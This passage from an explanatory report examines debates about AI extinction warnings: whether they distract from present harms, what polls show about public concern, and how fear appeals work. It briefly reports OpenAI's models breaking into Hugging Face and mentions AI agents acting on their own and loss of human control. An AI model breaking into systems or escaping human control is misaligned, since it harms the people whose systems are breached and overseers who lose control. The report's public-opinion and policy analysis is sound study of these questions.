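Lovely thinks no fake grassroots campaign could get a post 100 million views in a day, because if one could, "the AI industry would have a much better image". Leading the Future's record supports this argument. Its backers have more money for politics than Coxon's friends, yet they have not produced anything like Coxon's thread. But the argument doesn't rule out help from publicists, who can, without buying views, put a speaker in front of reporters at the right moment and let the audience spread the message.

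Frightening stories about AI already had an audience. Freethink cites a Guardian journalist who said in 2023 that the paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. Numbers like these give editors a reason to run frightening stories even without encouragement from donors. Fortune (2026) points out that people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Moskovitz and Tallinn were already funding the movement then, so their money can't by itself explain why Coxon's version spread so much further. New organisations such as Guidelight may have helped, as may the anger about data centres and the summer's break-ins.

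Who pays for these campaigns has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. Health charities paid for campaigns saying that smoking causes cancer, and cigarette companies paid for campaigns that cast doubt on it. Both sides hired professionals, but only the charities were right. Weiss-Blatt writes that "the validity of the claims hardly matters" to those who repeat the movement's scenarios, but it matters a great deal to everyone else.

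Organised promotion should, however, change how people count evidence. If a PR firm places the same researcher on ten programmes, the ten interviews are still evidence from one person. Ten accounts that repeat a super PAC's reply are likewise one source.

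## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many researchers who study AI's present harms say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from those harms. A reporter who spends the day on superintelligence can't spend it on a man police arrested because facial recognition software misidentified him, and a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings. But talk of extinction is a distraction in this sense only if it takes attention from subjects such as bias, labour exploitation, surveillance or misinformation, rather than from sport or tax policy.

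### Whose attention the critics mean

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the pause letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They complained that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI, and listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. This criticism was a little unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, though mostly as future dangers. Gebru and her colleagues wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for what their products do.

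In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender were mainly concerned about regulators. They blamed research from corporate labs for drawing officials towards "imaginary scenarios". They also thought the voluntary promises AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 hinted at an apocalypse instead of dealing with real problems. The editors of *Nature* argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*) and objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion.

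In Noema magazine, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers suggested that talk of extinction might distract from present harms because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to gather around one subject at a time.

The critics have several audiences in mind. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, mentions both the public and regulators in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. The audience matters because a newspaper reader can easily worry about two things at once, whereas editors have limited front-page space, legislatures limited time and foundations limited budgets. Talk of extinction could therefore distract the press, lawmakers or funders even if it doesn't distract the public.

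### The Zurich experiments

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

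Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about AI's present harms, the third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

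In the first study, participants rated how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up probability and severity. In the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in the third they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average answers. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of tests, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call an effect real.

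| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
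| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it. Six of the seven results for present harms also went up, but only one increase was clearly more than chance.

The exception is in Study 2, where the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points. The adjusted P value only just misses the usual threshold, and a critic could fairly call the drop a sign of distraction. But the larger Study 3 found a slight rise, with a 95% interval for impact of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, calculated from its estimate and unadjusted P value. The same calculation gives about −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood and −0.1 to +0.4 for capability on the ten-point scale, so a drop of much more than 0.2 points is unlikely on any of the three measures. The two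 results for impact differ by more than chance would usually produce. It isn't clear why, though Study 2 differed in including Britons and in having each participant rate only one statement of each kind instead of all of them.

The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes also said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

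Participants thought present harms considerably more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about the same. The similar impact ratings are odd if one outcome is biased software and the other is the end of humanity, but participants could not rate one a million times worse than the other on a scale that stops at ten.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of months of such headlines. Participants could also rate every risk as a high concern without having to choose between them, and the control group read nothing. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction might replace one about wage theft, and readers would then not learn about the wage theft. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes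 that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, responded to the paper by saying publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He doesn't think the argument has held up in policy either, because campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe have benefited from each other's efforts, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

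### What newspapers cover

Extinction makes up a fairly small part of news coverage of AI's dangers. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published by national outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to sort the harms in 16,312 of them. Existential risks, including loss of control and wars that AI might set off, appeared in 7.2%. Societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception appeared in 50.6%, and legal problems such as discrimination and invasion of privacy in 32.9%. These percentages are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched those of human coders only moderately well.

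Environmental damage appeared in 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter of the figure for existential risks. A critic who thinks existential risks get more coverage than data centres' use of water and power is right about that period. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks more than left-leaning ones did (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risks less (0.7% against 2.4%). That pattern fits the idea that coverage of existential risks crowds out coverage of environmental ones, but ordinary political differences over the environment explain it at least as well.

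Opinion pages in Sweden give a better idea of change over time. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading newspapers, the last of them from October 2023. They judged that 31 were mainly about short-term risks and 11 about long-term or existential ones, while 32 made no central argument about risk. Pieces on short-term risks increased the most after ChatGPT came out. One member of the team, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the 74, which a colleague classified. The headline of one translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Her team's count suggests that talk of extinction did little to hide present harms, at least on those pages.

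The space for AI stories can also grow. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022, and found that they focused more on current uses and effects than on speculative futures. Coverage of AI in the same papers then surged in 2023. If the number of stories about AI rose tenfold, as Ryazanov and colleagues found after ChatGPT's launch, and the share about present harms fell from 50% to 40%, readers would still see eight times as many stories about present harms as before. However, a front page can't grow this way, and all these samples end well before the warnings of September 2026.

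### What lawmakers discuss

If American senators were distracted from present harms in 2023 and 2024, the cause seems to have been optimism about AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and thinks they sidelined harms such as automated scams and pollution. She attributes this to three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve American values. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, spoke of curing cancer and helping to stop climate change, and said of the experts' proposal for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

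Leach looked for dominant ideas and did not time the speeches, so her study can't show how long the senators spent on extinction. The hearing topics give some indication, though, since one of the six hearings was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, both present concerns.

Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, and covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, had warned that October that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against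 AI Existential Risk* cites Biden's order and Newsom's decisions to argue that the distraction charge is largely unsupported. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but readers can check the laws themselves.

The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 is a stronger example for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with issues like these. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

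### Who gets the money

Groups concerned with existential risk have received far more money than most groups that work on present harms. But this money was diverted from work on bias or labour only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work, and many of them probably wouldn't have. People who gave because they feared extinction might have funded pandemic prevention instead.

Foundations that already supported work on present harms kept supporting it in 2023. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to efforts on present harms.

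These grants were one of five kinds of evidence considered in a late 2023 review by someone who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction. The others were new laws, Google searches, Twitter followers and a comparison with environmentalism. The reviewer called none of them conclusive alone, but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

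The search data were mixed. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright, a major dispute over training data, fell by about the same amount. Most other topics showed no clear effect. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic of the industry, gained followers sharply around the time of the warnings. Some of the new followers presumably came to hear them argue about extinction, which gave the critics an audience but didn't necessarily help workers whose employers were using software to underpay them.

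The comparison with environmentalism is the weakest of the five. Concern about climate change hasn't obviously stopped people from dealing with air pollution, but few environmentalists think climate change is imaginary, while many critics of AI think the risk of extinction is.

None of this evidence shows how much attention would have gone to bias or surveillance in 2023 without the extinction warnings, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to almost everything about AI at the same time. Present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the warnings. More indicators of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem.

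### Shared remedies and real conflicts

People who disagree about extinction can still want the same rules. Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, and said they had proposed them first. If companies had to document their training data and models, outsiders could look for both racial bias and dangerous abilities. Brauner and Chan's TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) argued that work on current problems could help to prevent extinction. One reason, according to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), is that the harm AI does to society and politics now can make other existential risks worse. Misinformation during a nuclear crisis would be an example.

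Other measures help mainly with one problem, so they do compete for engineers' time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of removing biased and toxic text from training data, which might make a model less prejudiced but do little to stop a highly capable one from pursuing the wrong aim.

A harder conflict concerns who should have access to powerful models. Anthropic's decision to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations makes sense to someone who fears misuse. But it also gives large technology companies a tool that others can't have, and Gebru and colleagues count the concentration of power among AI's present harms. A licensing system for the most capable models would raise the same problem.

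To choose between such measures, people need some idea of how large each danger is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the interest of governments and donors in existential risk requires a correspondingly strong argument, and challenges one of the two main ones. Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies to *Nature* with a rule from safety engineering: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, though such a loss would kill far fewer people than extinction (seven died on *Challenger*). Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss extinction because it seems unlikely, but it doesn't settle how many hearings a 1% or 5% chance of it deserves when wrongful arrests are already happening.

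## What polls show about public belief and concern

Soon after the pause letter came out in 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In all, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). YouGov has repeated the question several times since.

Feedback on social media and in the press led YouGov to check whether its earlier questions had influenced the answers. Before asking about extinction, the first poll had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether to pause its development, and had mentioned the letter's "profound risks to society and humanity". A second poll, of 1,000 citizens, dropped the question about intelligence and asked about a pause only after asking about extinction. It also asked about eight other ways humanity might end, and let people answer that AI could not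 possibly cause extinction, which 10% did. As in the first poll, 46% were concerned.

### The same questions over time

Concern did not climb steadily after that. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025). The June figure has a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll was about as precise, the six-point rise is only just larger than chance would usually produce. The clearest change since 2023 is among liberals, whose concern had risen a lot by September 2026, while conservatives' concern had not risen at all, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

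In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the result from late September.

| Repeated question | Group | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
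| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | All | 46% (April 2023), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| | Liberals | 42% (2023), 61% (September 2026) |
| | Conservatives | 45% (2023), 44% (September 2026) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | All | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | All | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

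Quinnipiac's are the only figures for the whole public that come from both before and after Jacob Coxon's thread, and they show no rise. This doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect, because someone who has just read about extinction may still think of deepfakes or customer service when a pollster asks about daily life. The figures do suggest that Americans had turned against AI before September.

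Polls from other countries are hard to compare because pollsters word their questions differently. In its daily question for 10 September 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". That measures belief, while the American question measures concern. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after that week's warnings. By October, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, British worries were mostly about privacy and trust, and half the country was using AI every week.

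### Why the percentages differ so much

Between a quarter and three quarters of Americans seem to fear extinction from AI, depending on the poll. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the lowest recent figure. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll that Public First ran for Politico a few days after Coxon's thread. Quinnipiac's headline figure is higher than that poll's.

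| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | How likely AI is to end the human race | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
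| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

These results are compatible, because one person could consistently give all of the recent answers. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, might not call it "likely" if he takes that to mean more probable than not. But he would surely call it at least a moderate risk, and he is concerned about it. Similarly, people buy fire insurance because a fire is possible, though few of them expect one. So it makes sense that the fewest people said extinction was likely, more saw at least a moderate risk, and the most were concerned.

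The three 2026 figures don't establish that belief surged over the summer, even though they rise from 27% to 63% to 73% in order of date. Comparing polls in the same way would also suggest that belief had fallen since 2023, when 44% told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, compared with The Argument's 27%. Another 2023 poll had already found a figure above 70%, with 76% of voters saying that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

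The strongest answers in the two September polls are much closer together. In Politico's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" and 20% called the risk "significant", for a total of 37%. In Quinnipiac's, 38% were very concerned. Politico's 63% also includes the 26% who chose "moderate". Landymore (2026) described this result under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but "terrified" fits at most the 37%.

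In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Many of those who fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of terrorists or foreign armies using AI rather than the loss of control that Coxon described.

Even answers to a carefully worded question may not reflect settled beliefs. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. This is illogical, because anyone worried about nuclear extinction is worried about extinction. Naming a cause seems to bring the danger to mind, as it did for the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed. Of the nine causes in the YouGov poll, AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Alien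 invasion ranked last, though 25% were still concerned about it.

### How opinion divides

Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023, and by September 2026 they were 17 points apart. The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 17% of each group thought humanity's destruction almost certain (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). It was larger when The Economist and YouGov asked on 18–21 September how serious AI's risks were, and 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans answered "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

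President Trump dismissed the warnings between those two polls, or during the first, and his voters may have followed him. But "AI risks" also include lost jobs and other dangers that Democrats might worry about more anyway. Conservatives' concern about extinction was almost the same in September as in 2023, so there is no sign that Trump reduced it, though he may have kept it from rising.

Polls differ on which party benefits from the issue of AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on 15 September that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for Democrats.

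Concern also varied with age and experience of AI. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people over 65. Frequent users of AI tools were also more concerned (63%) than people who never used them (37%). By summer 2026, frequent users were the more optimistic group on a broader question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, compared with 54% of non-users. The two surveys asked different questions, and the population of AI users had also changed between them. The frequent users of April 2023 had started using AI within months of ChatGPT's launch, while by 2026 most Americans had used it in the past month.

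### Belief without salience

Many voters who think AI is dangerous still consider other issues more important. Pollsters call an issue's importance to people, compared with other issues, its salience, and AI's salience is low. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two.

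Together, these numbers imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else (roughly 4 voters in 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the real gap may be slightly larger or may not exist. Either way, voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority, and most of the voters who named AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

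Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer from the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened. It is also possible that many people who tell a pollster extinction is "likely" don't believe it the way they believe rent is due on Friday. The Argument's title goes too far in saying these voters "don't care", since someone can care about AI and still put prices and health care first.

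Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, measures in more detail how important people consider different issues. In its method, called maxdiff, people repeatedly choose the most important of a few issues, and the firm combines their choices into a ranking. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) placed AI 30th of 40 issues in March, but found it rising faster than any other. Hashim and colleagues reported on 18 September that AI ranked 22nd, roughly level with crime, according to the firm's head, David Shor.

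AI therefore gained about eight places in six months, if Shor's list was the same length. These two readings can't show how much of the rise came in the ten days after Coxon's thread and how much during the spring and summer, when AI was already climbing. Ranks also don't show how much the score changed, because a small change can move an issue past several others with almost the same score.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank generally sympathetic to the technology industry, describes Blue Rose's work on AI as propaganda. Its *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the firm showed people an advertising script claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then measured how far this moved them towards Democrats. ITIF is right that no credible research supports the figure. The objection weakens Blue Rose's tests of political messages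 much more than its ranking of issues, which doesn't depend on the script unless people read it first.

Public attention to AI risk surged in September, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported for the Center for AI Safety in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. But people can follow a story closely for a week without changing what they vote on. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, report that by late October, fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll called AI or data centres the most important issue for their vote, while 22% named the economy. They also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem, placing it above education.

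These figures are too low to support the idea that September's warnings made AI a leading election issue. They don't show whether AI's importance to voters fell after September, because neither poll has a comparable figure from August, and asking people for their single top issue gives a much lower result than asking them to rank 40 issues. A November repeat of Blue Rose's ranking would be a fairer test.

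Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic campaign advertising, and one advertisement in Montana featured the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warning of extinction. Hashim thinks AI matters mostly because it adds to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills, and The Argument's numbers fit that view.

### What people want done, and whom they trust

Most Americans want AI companies to at least slow down, but fewer want them to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it. Independent safety standards were more popular than either option. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% were willing to require them even if they delayed progress.

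Support is lower when a question mentions the possible downsides of a slowdown. In a survey that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% would slow down even if China got ahead. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing because AI is "good enough" and continuing because better AI could bring large benefits, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. But a pause is a stronger measure than a slowdown, so the mention of benefits may not explain the lower figure. In 2023, YouGov tested the effect of arguments by randomly giving people different versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's warning, and 60% with both the warning and the critics' reply.

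Most Americans also wanted AI development to slow down before the September headlines. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a poll from August 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred slower development, and one from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that it needed to slow down. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation and chose which polls to include, but YouGov and Ipsos did the polling. In a May 2026 poll by The Economist and YouGov, 71% of respondents said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half said so in a September poll of voters reported by Gold (2026) in *The public wants a say in AI development*. Different pollsters asked different samples, so the lower figure is not evidence of a real fall, just as the jump from 27% to 73% was not evidence of a real rise.

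Many people think the government has done too little. Annenberg found that 65% held this view in the spring and 68% in the summer, a difference that could be due to chance. In October, most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

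Most people have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought the leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In the survey with the question about China, 60% thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers".

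These answers are compatible, since a person can distrust a tobacco executive and still believe him when he says that cigarettes are dangerous. Many Americans seem to accept the companies' warnings without trusting the companies to act on them. Americans also reject, by about two to one, the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch. They have no special knowledge of what executives privately believe, so this result is evidence only about public opinion.

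### Whether the headlines changed minds

Liberals became much more worried between 2023 and September 2026, but YouGov's comparison covers only those two dates, so it can't show whether headlines caused the change. In between, AI became far more capable, companies built data centres across the country, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Any of these could have frightened people directly. The break-in also helped persuade Coxon to speak out, so some of the warnings and some of the public's worry may have had the same cause.

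The effects of September's events are no easier to separate. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, points out that OpenAI had published worried blog posts over the weekend just before Coxon's thread appeared. Within days, the heads of the largest labs asked for a slowdown, Barack Obama joined them, and Trump attacked the idea, all during an election campaign. A poll from the middle of the month measures the combined effect of these events.

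Poll results can also change without anyone changing their mind. Most polls interview a new group of people each time, and someone who is worried about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it when it is in the news. Pollsters usually try to correct for age, education and past votes, but they can't easily correct for this change in who is willing to answer.

A panel survey avoids part of the problem by interviewing the same people again. Annenberg questioned 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres near their homes rose by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). The share who expected AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3, so it may not have changed. Opposition to data centres therefore grew without a clear rise in pessimism about AI in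 general, a difference that a poll asking only one of the two questions would have missed.

Many people evidently changed their answers in the four months between the two surveys, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the average. The correlation between people's expectations of AI's impact in the two surveys was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. A single reader's increased worry in September is therefore poor evidence that the headlines caused it.

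Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so its panel offers a good baseline for measuring later changes in opinion. Annenberg could re-interview the same people and compare those who had followed the September warnings with those who had barely noticed them. If the share expecting harm rose by 12 points in the first group and 4 in the second, the 4 points would be a rough estimate of the effect of other events on everyone, and the extra 8 might be due to the warnings. This would not be proof, because people who follow AI news could also have reacted more strongly to the break-ins.

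However, Annenberg's published questions don't mention extinction. To measure changes in fear of extinction, YouGov would have to re-interview people who answered its question before September. It recruits from a standing panel, so it could probably reach many of them.

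## How frightening messages change attitudes and behaviour

Unlike polls, experiments can separate the effect of a headline from everything else that happened that week, because researchers decide at random who reads a frightening message. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s, mostly on health. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour.

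### How a fear appeal is supposed to work

The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Witte built it by combining several earlier theories and restoring fear as a factor, according to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*.

In Witte's model, a person first judges how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they give it no more thought. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether anything would help. They need to believe both that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that they can take it (self-efficacy).

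A frightened person who believes that a protective action works, and that they can take it, will try to reduce the danger. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives looking for information and planning to get vaccinated as examples. Someone who doubts either point tries to reduce the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message. One person may therefore book an appointment after reading a leaflet, while another who is equally frightened throws it away.

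Coxon's thread describes a threat that is about as severe as possible and would affect every reader, but it gives readers little to do about it. Governments or companies would have to impose the temporary ban he raised, and many headlines left the ban out. If Witte is right, a lot of people who believed the warning would have looked for a reason to stop thinking about it.

### What the health research found

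*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared a group that saw a more frightening message with a group that saw a milder one or none. The overall effect was 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), so the average person in the frightened group ended up closer to the message's recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

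| Kind of message | Samples | Effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement that the action works or is feasible | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without such a statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends doing something once | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
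| High fear compared with moderate fear | 21 | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

Adding a statement about what works was associated with an effect twice as large, as Witte's model predicts. But messages without one still had a positive effect on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message that reliably backfired. These findings are weaker support for frightening people about AI than they seem, because a smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows that quitting would help, even if the poster doesn't mention it, whereas few people know what would reduce the risk from superintelligence.

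The last row of the table suggests a writer gains nothing by making a moderately frightening message more frightening, though it is based on only 21 samples. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advised against relying on fear alone. She thought teaching people the skills they need to change would usually work better.

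*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. There is less evidence about what people do than about what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

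The speaker's credibility may matter as much as the remedy. In a 1975 experiment by Fukada, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included, a frightening message from a credible source that also said what would help had an effect of 0.89, compared with −0.19 for one from a less credible source that did not say what would help. Each figure comes from only 76 women, and a small 2008 experiment found a slightly larger effect for the less credible source, so the question is still open. It matters for AI because many of the warnings come from company executives whom most Americans distrust.

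### Sharing a warning and acting on it

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on frightening messages. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the eleven was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

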